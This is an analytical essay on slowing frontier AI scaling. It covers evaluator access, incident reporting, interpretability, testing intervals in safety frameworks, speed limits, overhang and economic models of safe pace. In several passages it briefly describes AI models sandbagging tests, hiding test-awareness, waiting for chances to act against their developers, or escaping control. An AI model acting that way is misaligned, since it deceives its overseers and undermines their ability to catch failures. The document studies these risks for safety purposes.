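Amodei proposes that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for other companies.

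METR's reviews show how much access matters. For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different part of Anthropic's August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the report's internal version to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They called their review relatively lightweight. For the November assessment, METR saw the underlying data, so it could compare what Anthropic had told the public with what Anthropic's own indicators implied. Access had also helped a year earlier. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about GPT-5 and let METR use AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not performing badly on purpose.

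Evaluators with this kind of access might also catch a mistake like Google's, which would be nearly impossible to detect from test results alone. But the company still controls much of this access. In the November assessment, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

This method benefits a great deal from more time and doesn't need stronger models. METR had access to Anthropic's data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' time horizons would have grown by more than 60% in that period. If capability rose more slowly, the evaluators' findings would still describe the company's current models when published.

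#### Incident reports

Tests cover the failures somebody thought to look for, and incidents can reveal others. If companies share details of their incidents, each can learn from failures it hasn't yet had. AISI reported its own incident in August, paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and worked on its security. It then added real-time monitoring, restricted internet access more tightly and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

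Incident reports include only failures that somebody noticed and was willing to disclose. They rarely include the number of tasks the agents completed without trouble, so a developer can't easily work out a failure rate. A company with better monitoring may report more incidents and look less safe than one that misses its own.

More time at one level of capability makes rare failures easier to find. If a failure happens once in every 10,000 tasks, a developer has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 tasks and a 95% chance in 30,000. A large company can run that many tasks quickly, so investigating and fixing a failure usually takes longer than finding it. AISI needed about two months to report its incident, strengthen its security and restart most of its testing, which is more than half the doubling time METR found for horizons. But developers learn about existing models this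 way, and a stronger one may fail in new ways.

#### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model's behavior or written output. If a tool could detect when a model internally represented a run as a likely test, even when its output didn't mention this, testers could set those runs aside. Interpretability might also show whether a drop in the shortcuts a model openly discusses reflects a drop in the shortcuts it takes.

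In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

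For now, interpretability can support other evidence but can't replace it. Developers would need to check a tool against cases where they already know what the model is doing, and repeat the check for each new model. They would also need to be careful about training models to satisfy the tool, since that might damage the tool's evidence as Google's penalty damaged written reasoning.

Researchers can do most of this work on existing models, so it depends more on time than on further gains in capability. Focusing on the next 18 months makes sense if much more powerful AI may arrive soon. If developers slowed down for several years, the more ambitious goal of explaining a whole network could become worth pursuing again.

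## Scaling in small steps

A developer can learn a lot about its limit from the models it already has, but it will eventually want a more capable one. Under slow scaling, it would take one small step, spend time testing and fixing problems, and then decide whether to take another.

### The scaling loop

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes an early version of this procedure. A developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities and pauses if the model fails. Other developers are notified and pause similar work. The first developer then investigates, adds precautions and resumes only when it meets a safety threshold. In slow scaling, the developer stops to check after every step, even those that seem to go well, rather than only after a failed test.

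1. The developer forecasts how capable its next model will be and how wrong that forecast might be.
2. It chooses a step smaller than its safety margin, with room for the forecast error.
3. It trains the model, stopping at planned points to test the unfinished version.
4. It tests the finished model in a closed environment, trying hard to bring out everything the model can do.
5. It strengthens the safeguards where the tests exposed weaknesses, and tests the repairs.
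6. It lets a small number of staff use the model under close monitoring.
7. It widens use to the rest of the company, and later to customers.
8. It updates its estimate of where control fails and decides whether to start again.

Developers already do some of this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into contained research, closely monitored internal use and external release, with different safeguards for each. OpenAI also took smaller steps for a while in August, partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because several days of tests had left it unable to rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause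 in reinforcement learning on its latest models, during which staff strengthened the research environment and extended monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered.

The tests gave OpenAI a useful but late warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that by 1 September the company had concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold. The step that produced Astra had therefore been too large for a warning to come before the model reached that threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had included a hypothetical case in which staff forecast a critical cyber risk up to six months ahead, before the model had finished training. The first two stages of the loop are meant to provide that kind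 of lead time.

### How much risk a step adds

The formula for the highest controllable level can also give the risk of a single step. As before, the developer's best guess is that control fails at level 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and each level is one doubling of effective compute. Suppose it has somehow established that control holds at level 5.35. The chance that control fails somewhere between there and a higher level c is

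P(T < c, given T > 5.35) = [Φ((c − 10) / 2) − Φ(−2.325)] / [1 − Φ(−2.325)]

For a step of half a doubling, to 5.85, this is about 0.9%. For a full doubling, to 6.35, it is about 2.4%.

Splitting the full doubling into two half-steps doesn't change the total risk. The second half-step has a 1.5% chance of crossing the failure point, which is higher than the first because it is closer to the best guess of where that point is. Together the two come to 2.4%. If the failure point is at 6.1, a developer that reaches 6.35 has passed it however many stops it made on the way, so small steps help only if the developer does something useful at the stops.

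| How the developer gets from 5.35 to 6.35 | Total chance of passing the failure point |
|---|---|
| One full step | 2.4% |
| Two half-steps, with nothing learned or improved in between | 2.4% |
| Two half-steps, where tests at 5.85 would reveal half of the failures that lie just ahead | 1.7% |
| Two half-steps, with safeguards improved by a quarter of a doubling in between | 1.6% |
| Two half-steps, with safeguards improved by half a doubling in between | 0.9% |

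In the last row, the safeguards improve by as much as capability rises, so the second half-step adds no risk. This assumes the developer knows the improvement is real, and if it is only probable, some of the risk remains. The comparison suggests that a developer should pace its steps by how fast it can improve and test its safeguards, and that waiting without doing either does not reduce the risk.

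A limit on the risk of each step is also much weaker than a limit on the total risk. If the developer accepts a 1% chance of failure per step and learns only that control has held so far, its first step can be 0.54 doublings, or about 45% more effective compute, and its second only 0.34 doublings. The steps keep shrinking, but after ten of them the total chance that the developer has lost control is still almost 10%.

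### Why an uneventful step may be weak evidence

These figures assume that after each step the developer knows whether control has held. In practice, it may know only that nothing bad happened.

How much the developer learns from a quiet period depends on how likely failed safeguards were to cause visible trouble. After a full doubling, the developer starts with a 2.4% chance that control has failed. If failed safeguards had a 90% chance of causing visible trouble, a quiet period lowers this figure to about 0.2%. If they had a 50% chance, it falls only to 1.2%, and if they had a 10% chance, only to 2.2%.

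Several things could keep trouble from appearing. A model with good aims never tests the safeguards, and one with bad aims may be waiting for a better opportunity. A model may also do worse on tests than it could. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this "sandbagging" and proposes either finding tests that overcome it or using a cautiously high estimate of the model's abilities.

Testers can miss a model's abilities even when the model isn't deceiving them. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low (Anthropic, 2026). Still, a developer that relied on such results to choose its next step could be starting from a more capable model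 than it thought.

Several steps in a row without visible problems provide less evidence than they seem to, because the same explanation may account for all of them. The developer can get better evidence by having people attack the safeguards at each new level, using the new model's full abilities, because any absence of problems would then at least follow an attempt to cause them.

### Testing intervals in the first safety frameworks

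The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) is the clearest published example of scaling in steps smaller than the safety margin. It committed Anthropic to test for the next level of dangerous capability every time effective compute grew 4-fold, even during training. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a 6-fold buffer in effective compute below the level of concern.

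In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering the tests, and its effective compute then grows 4-fold before the next round. With a 6-fold buffer, that is still only two-thirds of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous, so training could safely continue during testing. To make the tests trigger early, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks was enough to trigger them.

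Effective compute was a poor measure of improvements made after pretraining, such as better fine-tuning or tools, so Anthropic also promised to test every three months. It expected that more dangerous models might require tests each time effective compute doubled. If a test gave a warning and the necessary safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It might find the test too cautious and replace it. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, staff would immediately lock down its weights and senior managers would consider deleting them.

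OpenAI's first framework, published three months later, set a shorter interval between tests. OpenAI planned to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Testing after breakthroughs matters because they can improve a model without a larger training run. OpenAI did not set a numerical buffer.

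Anthropic soon had trouble with its testing schedule. One round finished three days late, and the company found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to make the tests thorough or improve their methods. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, keeping the 4-fold compute trigger. It gave up the fixed 6-fold buffer because nobody could predict precisely how far a model was from a dangerous threshold, and in one area its tests had never been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic thought this mattered little while capabilities rose smoothly, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

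The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 allowed the company to deploy or keep a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to say with confidence that a model remained below the threshold for automated AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it wanted. Later that month, it rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

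The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no interval based on compute. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These are deadlines for reporting, and Anthropic may test more often. But no public rule now ensures that it will stop and check before capability rises by a given amount.

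OpenAI's 2025 framework covers testing during development and before deployment. Because reasoning models had made releases more frequent, OpenAI planned to rely on tests it could run quickly and often, and to check them with occasional deeper studies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended a stricter checkpoint, which would require structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would fit the loop well, but OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make it a rule.

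Anthropic had a good reason to lengthen the interval between tests, since a hurried test may be worse than a later, careful one. But it could have given testers more time without allowing more progress between tests by training more slowly, so that they had six months to examine the amount of progress that previously took three.

### When six months becomes a larger step

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, makes intervals measured in months less protective. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, a company uses three times as much compute each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows 9-fold. If progress becomes twice as fast, the company makes two years' progress in one, and its effective compute grows 81-fold.

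Over six months, the same change turns a 3-fold increase into a 9-fold one. Only the 3-fold increase would fit within Anthropic's old 6-fold buffer. The table applies these rates to the developer that starts at level 5.35 and doesn't improve its safeguards.

| Pace of progress | Growth in effective compute over six months | Doublings | Chance of passing the failure point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3-fold | 1.6 | 5% |
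| Twice as fast | 9-fold | 3.2 | 22% |
| Three times as fast | 27-fold | 4.8 | 52% |

METR estimates that Anthropic is already improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is the pace in the middle row. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines a more extreme case as critical, in which AI produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. At that pace, six months would contain about six generations.

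In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) use the term "adaptation lag" for safeguards and government oversight falling behind rapidly changing capabilities. They estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, and recommend strengthening control and security as AI automates more of the research. AI may also shorten this preparation, and OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon. But people still have to decide whether to trust that work, and faster models don't shorten the time it takes to gain several months of experience with a new safeguard.

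A developer could go back to triggers based on capability but keep a time limit, testing at every half-doubling or every three months, whichever came first. If progress sped up, the tests would come more often until the testers couldn't keep up, and the developer would then have to slow its training.

### Forethought's company speed limit

Forethought proposes a speed limit under which a company develops AI no faster than its procedures can safely handle, and gives several reasons for it. When progress is faster, tests go out of date sooner, outside overseers have less time to review decisions, and staff have less time to discover dangers that nobody was testing for. An employee who sees the company breaking its own rules may not be able to raise the alarm before the next model arrives. A public limit might also reassure rivals that the company won't suddenly leap ahead, which would give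 them less reason to rush.

Forethought doesn't suggest a particular speed, but a company can use the loop to choose one. If a full cycle of testing, repair and review takes three months and the largest acceptable step is half a doubling, the limit is two doublings a year, or 4-fold growth in effective compute. This is less than half the 9-fold growth in Anthropic's example. If the cycle took six months, the limit would be one doubling a year.

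The company would also have to know how fast it is progressing. Forethought recommends measuring every two months how quickly better software is reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. The measurement should include gains from prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which a count of training compute would miss. The company should pause if, within 18 months, it makes three years' worth of software progress at the 2020–23 pace, unless it already has strong protections. The long period makes a run of luck less likely to trigger a pause. If AI is very likely causing the faster progress, one year's worth in six months would be enough to trigger one.

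This alarm is meant to go off before AI triples the pace of software progress. At three times the old pace, a company that used to halve the compute it needed for training every year would increase its effective compute 8-fold in a year without adding any chips. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic may be near the warning level, although METR used a later baseline and measured progress on tasks, which also reflects additional compute.

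Forethought considered the speed limit somewhat less important than security, alignment and monitoring, and outside oversight, and described the proposal as a rough note. The proposal allowed a company to adopt a new policy with a higher limit, so a company under pressure could raise the limit just when it became inconvenient. This would be harder if the company had to show that its cycle of testing and repair had become faster.

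### The overhang objection

A slowdown could make a later jump in capability more dangerous. While a developer holds its models back, manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the slowdown ends, the developer can use all of this at once. The gap between what it could build and what it has built is called an overhang.

The objection is strong against a complete halt that ends abruptly. Suppose a developer stops at level 5.35 for two years while the effective compute available to it keeps growing 9-fold a year. It could then train a model with 81 times as much effective compute, a step of 6.3 doublings. If its safeguards and knowledge hadn't improved, the chance of passing the failure point in that step would be about 80%. A developer that had scaled steadily would have run the same total risk, but with many opportunities to notice a problem and stop.

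One reply is that a developer that came out of a halt with an overhang could go back to half-doublings, because it wouldn't have to use all its chips in one run. OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it did smaller ones, although it could presumably have gone ahead. Standing restraint of the kind Carlsmith recommends would cover a developer with an overhang, but only while the restraint lasted. If a law expired or new managers took over, the developer would already have the chips for a large jump and wouldn't be delayed by waiting for more.

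Slow scaling also builds up less overhang than a halt. If available effective compute grows 9-fold a year and the developer uses 4-fold growth, the gap after two years is about 5-fold instead of 81-fold. Slowing research on better algorithms reduces the overhang further. In Anthropic's example, chips and algorithms each contribute a 3-fold increase a year, so a halt that also stopped all algorithmic progress would leave a 9-fold overhang after two years, from chips alone. In practice, spillovers from safety research would make it larger.

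Unused algorithms are harder to manage than unused chips. Forethought points out that rivals can roughly observe how much compute a company has, but progress in algorithms and data is hard to measure or control. Outsiders could see a warehouse of idle chips and agree on how fast to bring them into use. But only a few researchers might know about unused algorithms, and a thief could copy them. Chips also carry a risk, because a developer can use them to run more copies of its existing models. If those copies do capability research, the overhang of algorithms grows too.

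Safety improvements also accumulate during a slowdown. Suppose that two years of work raise the developer's best guess for the failure point from 10 to 12 and halve the standard deviation to 1. At a 1% chance of failure, the highest level it can control rises from 5.35 to 9.67. Using the whole 9-fold overhang from chips would take the developer to 8.52, which is below this limit, but using the 81-fold overhang would take it to 11.69, which is above it. With less progress on safety, using even the smaller overhang in full could exceed the limit.

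The objection is therefore a reason for developers to avoid a halt that they expect to end suddenly, and to slow capability research as well as training. The objection is much weaker against a slowdown in which capability keeps rising and safeguards improve faster than the overhang grows.

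## Mathematical models of how fast to go

A developer that scales in small steps has to choose how long to wait between them. Waiting gives it time to improve its safeguards but prolongs the period in which its existing models could cause a catastrophe. Several economists have modelled this trade-off, and they disagree about when slower progress is safer, mainly because they make different assumptions about how safety improves with time.

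### State risk and step risk

State risk builds up with every month a company spends at a given level of capability. A model in daily use has repeated chances to act against its developer, so two months are about twice as risky as one. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, because training a stronger model may itself be dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the same distinction but calls step risk "transition risk".

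If nothing else changes, going half as fast doubles the state risk and leaves the step risk the same. Slowing down can lower both, but only if safety knowledge grows in the meantime.

Suppose a dangerous stretch of capability takes six months to cross at full speed. The company faces a state risk of 2% for each month it spends in the stretch, plus a step risk of 12% in total for crossing it. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of these risks. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is close to H when H is small.

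| Situation | H at full speed (state + step) | H at half speed (state + step) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge does not grow | 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24 | 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36 |
| Safety research halves the risk every eight months, and at full speed the dangerous stretch is a year away | 0.033 + 0.033 = 0.066 | 0.019 + 0.009 = 0.028 |
| Safety research halves the risk every eight months, and the dangerous stretch begins now | 0.094 + 0.094 = 0.187 | 0.149 + 0.075 = 0.224 |

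In the middle row, going at half speed gives researchers an extra year before the danger begins, which more than makes up for the longer exposure. In the last row, the company is already in danger, and slowing down adds more state risk than it removes in step risk. A company that wants to go slowly should therefore start before its models become dangerous.

### Gan's model of a company's compute

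Gan's model of how a company divides its compute includes both kinds of risk. Capability research gets a share x, safety research s and customers i, so x + s + i = 1. The company's total compute K doubles every six months. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period at the pace

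dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here φ(F) is the current model's productivity as a researcher, which rises tenfold over the period. The elasticity ε is how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it to one half, so halving capability research's share of compute cuts the pace to 1/√2, or about 71%, of its original value. This would extend an 18-month takeoff period by only 4.1 months, because the company reaches the later levels when it has more chips. If compute didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months.

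Safety knowledge S grows according to

dS/dt = σ × [½ + ½ √(s / 0.05)]

Half of the learning at the normal safety share of 5% needs no dedicated compute. It might come from studying models already in use, for example. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Knowledge then scales down all later risk:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

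The term h(F) is the state risk at capability F, and k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained. In the baseline, σ is 0.086 per month, which halves the hazard about every eight months at the normal safety share.

A regulator chooses the shares that minimise the chance of catastrophe within two limits. A budget caps the value of the services that customers lose, and a deadline requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late. The deadline represents a rival that might overtake the company.

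The baseline assumes that the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, that the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and that the chance of catastrophe is 75%. It also assumes an even split between state and step risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, a figure also from that example. Gan also ran the model with a starting risk of 25%.

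The next table shows what the company can achieve if customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff period, equivalent to about two months of service.

| Plan | Safety research's share of compute | Risk, starting from 75% | Risk, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| One constant share | 14.8% | 58% | 16% |
| Share set separately for each of twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

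Capability research keeps its 50% in all these plans, so every new level of capability arrives on the original date. The fall in risk from 75% to 51% therefore supports more safety research, but not slower progress. At this budget, also letting the regulator cut capability research would lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

Slowing down matters more when society will accept a larger loss. Suppose customers can give up 69% of the value of their services and cannot use any compute freed at the end of the takeoff period. The best plan delays capability by up to about five months and reduces the risk to 14.5%. With the same limit on losses but no cuts to capability research, the risk would be 30%.

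The results also depend on the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because AI that people still control can help align its successors. In a variant where state risk continues at its final rate and falls only as safety knowledge grows, the chance of catastrophe is 99% with a constant safety share of 14.5%.

### Customers or capability research

Extra compute for safety research can come from customers or from capability research. Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety research delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months. At the allocation Gan examined, this move reduces the hazard 25% more than taking the point from customers, because researchers have more time before each level arrives. But customers have to wait longer for better models and for any compute freed from capability research at the end of the period.

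The choice therefore depends on what happens to that compute. If customers can use all of it immediately, their share jumps to 95% at the end of the takeoff period, and delaying this jump deprives them of a lot of service. Taking compute from capability research reduces the hazard by 0.062 for each unit of service lost in this case, compared with 0.084 for taking it from customers. If customers can't use any of the freed compute, they lose less service from the delay, and the figure for capability research rises to 0.111. The two sources are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5% of compute.

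This answer depends on how the company initially divides its compute. A company that puts more than about 64% of its compute into capability research should take safety compute from that share, however much compute customers could use later, because each percentage point moved causes less delay when the share is that large. Gan reports, citing Anthropic's registration statement, that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. If all of that went to capability research, Anthropic should fund more safety research by slowing its capability research. But the 73% includes free users and some safety work, so the share for capability research alone could be below 64%.

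Taking compute from capability research also becomes more attractive as the budget grows, because each further cut to customers' share hurts them more. In the baseline, capability research becomes the better source once customers are giving up about 30% of the value of their services, even if customers could use all the freed compute later.

### Why safety research should come early

Safety knowledge gained early lowers the risk at every later level of capability, so it reduces total risk more than knowledge gained near the end, when little of the risk remains. Diverting compute from customers early also gives up less useful work, because the models are weaker. The best two-stage plan gives safety research 25.8% of compute for the first 30% of the increase in capability and 5% after that. It cuts the risk from 75% to 52%, compared with 58% for the best constant share.

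Any cuts to capability research should also come mostly early. An early delay gives researchers more time before every later level, and the company spends the extra months at levels where the state risk is still low. With a budget of 34.5% and customers able to use all the freed compute, the best plan found cuts capability research most at the very start and restores its full share after 15% of the climb.

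This result conflicts with the view that an extra month is worth more once AI is very powerful, and with Christiano's expectation that most of the effective safety work will happen on systems close to being dangerous. They differ because Gan assumes that a month of safety research adds as much knowledge with a weak model as with a strong one. Safety research would have to become more than about three times as productive over the takeoff period before its share should rise relative to customers' share. Nobody knows whether it will, but a researcher who thinks today's models can't show the most important failures should give this result little weight.

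### When safety research also advances capability

Up to this point, the model assumes that safety research has no capability spillovers. Gan then tests what happens if each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as one fifth of a unit of capability compute. This is the same ratio that the AI Futures Project assumed in its forecast. The pace of capability, compared with the baseline, becomes

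pace = √[(x + 0.2s) / (0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05)]

When 50% of compute goes to capability research and 14.5% to safety research, capability rises about 2% faster than in the baseline. The chance of catastrophe is 58.7% instead of 58.0%, so spillovers of this size do little direct harm when a company is already moving quickly.

Spillovers matter more to a regulator that has to fix the split before knowing how safety research works. Gan compared 13 versions of the technology and looked for a constant split that would do reasonably well in all of them. In the ten versions without spillovers, the risk under the chosen split was at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the best constant split for that version. In the three with spillovers, it was up to 5.9 points higher at the smallest budget and up to 8.4 points higher at the largest.

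Spillovers cause this gap because, when safety research also advances capability, the company can shift more compute into it without missing the deadline or delaying better models for customers. A regulator that knew about the spillovers would require more safety research, but without that knowledge it has to choose a split that would be workable even if there were none. At the smallest budget, if customers can use all the freed compute, learning whether spillovers exist would remove the whole 5.9-point loss, while learning whether safety research is unusually weak would remove none of it. Gan assumes the regulator could learn this perfectly and for free, which would be hard in practice.

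Spillovers look helpful here because both of the regulator's limits penalise delay, but they are much less helpful to a developer trying to go very slowly. Suppose a company cuts capability research to 2% of compute, the lowest share Gan allows, and moves the other 48 percentage points to safety research. Without spillovers, capability would rise at 20% of the baseline pace and the takeoff period would last about 40 months. With spillovers, capability would rise at about 50% of the baseline pace and the period would last about 27 months. Even if the company ended capability research and gave safety research 55% of its compute, capability would rise at 46% of the baseline pace.

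The result depends heavily on the assumed ratio and on the square root, which makes the first units of compute the most productive. But in the model, cutting capability research slows progress only to a limited extent if the company moves all the freed compute into safety research with spillovers. To go slower, the company would have to choose safety projects with smaller spillovers, give the compute to customers or leave it idle.

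### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator could instead limit capability, which would cover progress from any source, including spillovers. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company whose technology may turn out to be good or harmful. People learn which it is partly by scaling the technology up and partly by waiting, but they can't undo the scaling. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others.

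Suppose using a technology fully is worth 10 a year if it is safe and −100 a year if it is dangerous, and there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Over two years, going ahead at once is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 9. If waiting a year would show whether it is dangerous, waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so society should wait. A company that bears only a tenth of the harm expects 18 from going ahead, so it won't wait unless someone makes it.

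The regulator can solve this by banning use in the first year and setting a new limit when the evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose if it controlled development, given what it knows by then.

The company may go more slowly than the cap. In the example, if it privately discovers that the chance of danger is 70%, it expects −8 from going ahead and 3 from waiting, so it waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under their assumptions, a company that stays below the cap does so for reasons that are also good for society on average. The adaptive speed limit therefore gives the best guaranteed outcome, whatever else the company knows and however much of the harm it ignores. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that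 the regulator would never later want to replace.

The case for delay depends on learning and irreversibility. If nobody learned anything during the example's one-year wait, waiting would be worth only 4.5 and the right cap would allow full use immediately. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if researchers can use the time to make a harmful technology safe, a case closer to the purpose of slow scaling.

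The proof doesn't specify how fast AI should progress. It also assumes that the regulator can observe the level of the technology, can enforce the cap absolutely and wants what society wants. The last assumption holds less well for Forethought's company speed limit, because the company sets the limit itself.

### When two companies race

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has only one company, and Gan represents rivals by a fixed deadline. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that react to each other. Each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. If the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

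A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises at full speed, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. If r is the rate at which the companies discount future profits, and both start at the threshold with current profits of 1, the value of each company is

1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both stay exactly at the threshold

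1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both race

Staying at the threshold is worth more when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth the companies give up by slowing down together. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress still hurts it.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, these two limits are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, restraint can't last, because either company would gain by racing. If it is above 1, racing by both can't last, because each would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing. Between the limits, either outcome can last. Both companies would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down if the other will race regardless.

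A more dangerous technology therefore makes restraint easier, since the companies have more to lose. Faster progress on safety also helps, because the companies can stay within the threshold while giving up less growth.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide a new model before deploying it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. With the values above, r = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, restraint can last only if the rival's reaction is delayed by at most 0.61 units of time. In that time, a racing company's own progress would multiply its profits about 3.4-fold. With a hazard of 0.6, the longest delay that still allows restraint is 0.09 units, enough to raise profits by only about a fifth. Rules that reveal internal models quickly would therefore help most when the risk is only just large enough to justify restraint.

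These results assume that both companies know where the safety threshold is and how large the hazard is above it. Real companies are uncertain about both, and a company that underestimates the hazard may race when restraint would be more profitable. The results also assume that safety improves at a fixed rate, which leaves out what the companies could gain by using the time for safety research. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models companies that can fund safety research and splits the pressure to race into three parts: companies discount the future, ignore some of the risk they create for others, and want to win the prize for coming first.

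### The formal case for going faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the pace of technology in general, and the risk that it leads to human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Suppose the risk per year depends only on the level of technology A. The total risk is then

∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

where δ(A) is the risk per year at level A and dA/dt is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed at every level halves the total, because people spend half as long at each level. If technology stops advancing at a level with any risk, a catastrophe is certain in the long run. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000.

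Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The risk may therefore rise at first and fall later. In a simulation where today's risk is about 0.1% a year, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

In the 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero "and may easily be high". They don't rule out that growth above that rate would be more dangerous, so the argument doesn't imply that every speed is safe.

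The result that faster is safer depends on the assumption that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the risk per year is (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2), where t is time. The first factor is technology, which grows faster if k is larger. The second is safety measures, which improve with time at the same rate however fast technology grows. If k is 0.5, the total risk over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If k is 1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

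Slow scaling is closer to the counterexample, because it slows capability research while safety research continues. Gan's model gives some idea of how fast safety has to improve for this to work. In the baseline, about 15% of compute goes to safety research and the hazard halves roughly every six months. Leaving aside any benefit of giving the freed compute to safety, a small cut in capability research adds risk only if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as in the baseline, so that the hazard takes more than about three years to halve. If researchers learned nothing from safety research, Gan's model would give the same result as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, that going slower through risky levels is more dangerous.

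Rushing may also make each step riskier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the risk per year proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If policy doesn't change, the total risk over a given series of technologies is then proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 0, all the risk is state risk, and doubling the speed halves the total. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total by 41%.

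In Gan's model, ζ equals 1 for step risk, so a company that rushes a training run faces no more step risk than one that takes its time. Forethought's reasons for a speed limit, such as staff having less time to notice dangers when progress is fast, suggest a higher value. If so, Gan's model understates the benefit of going slowly.

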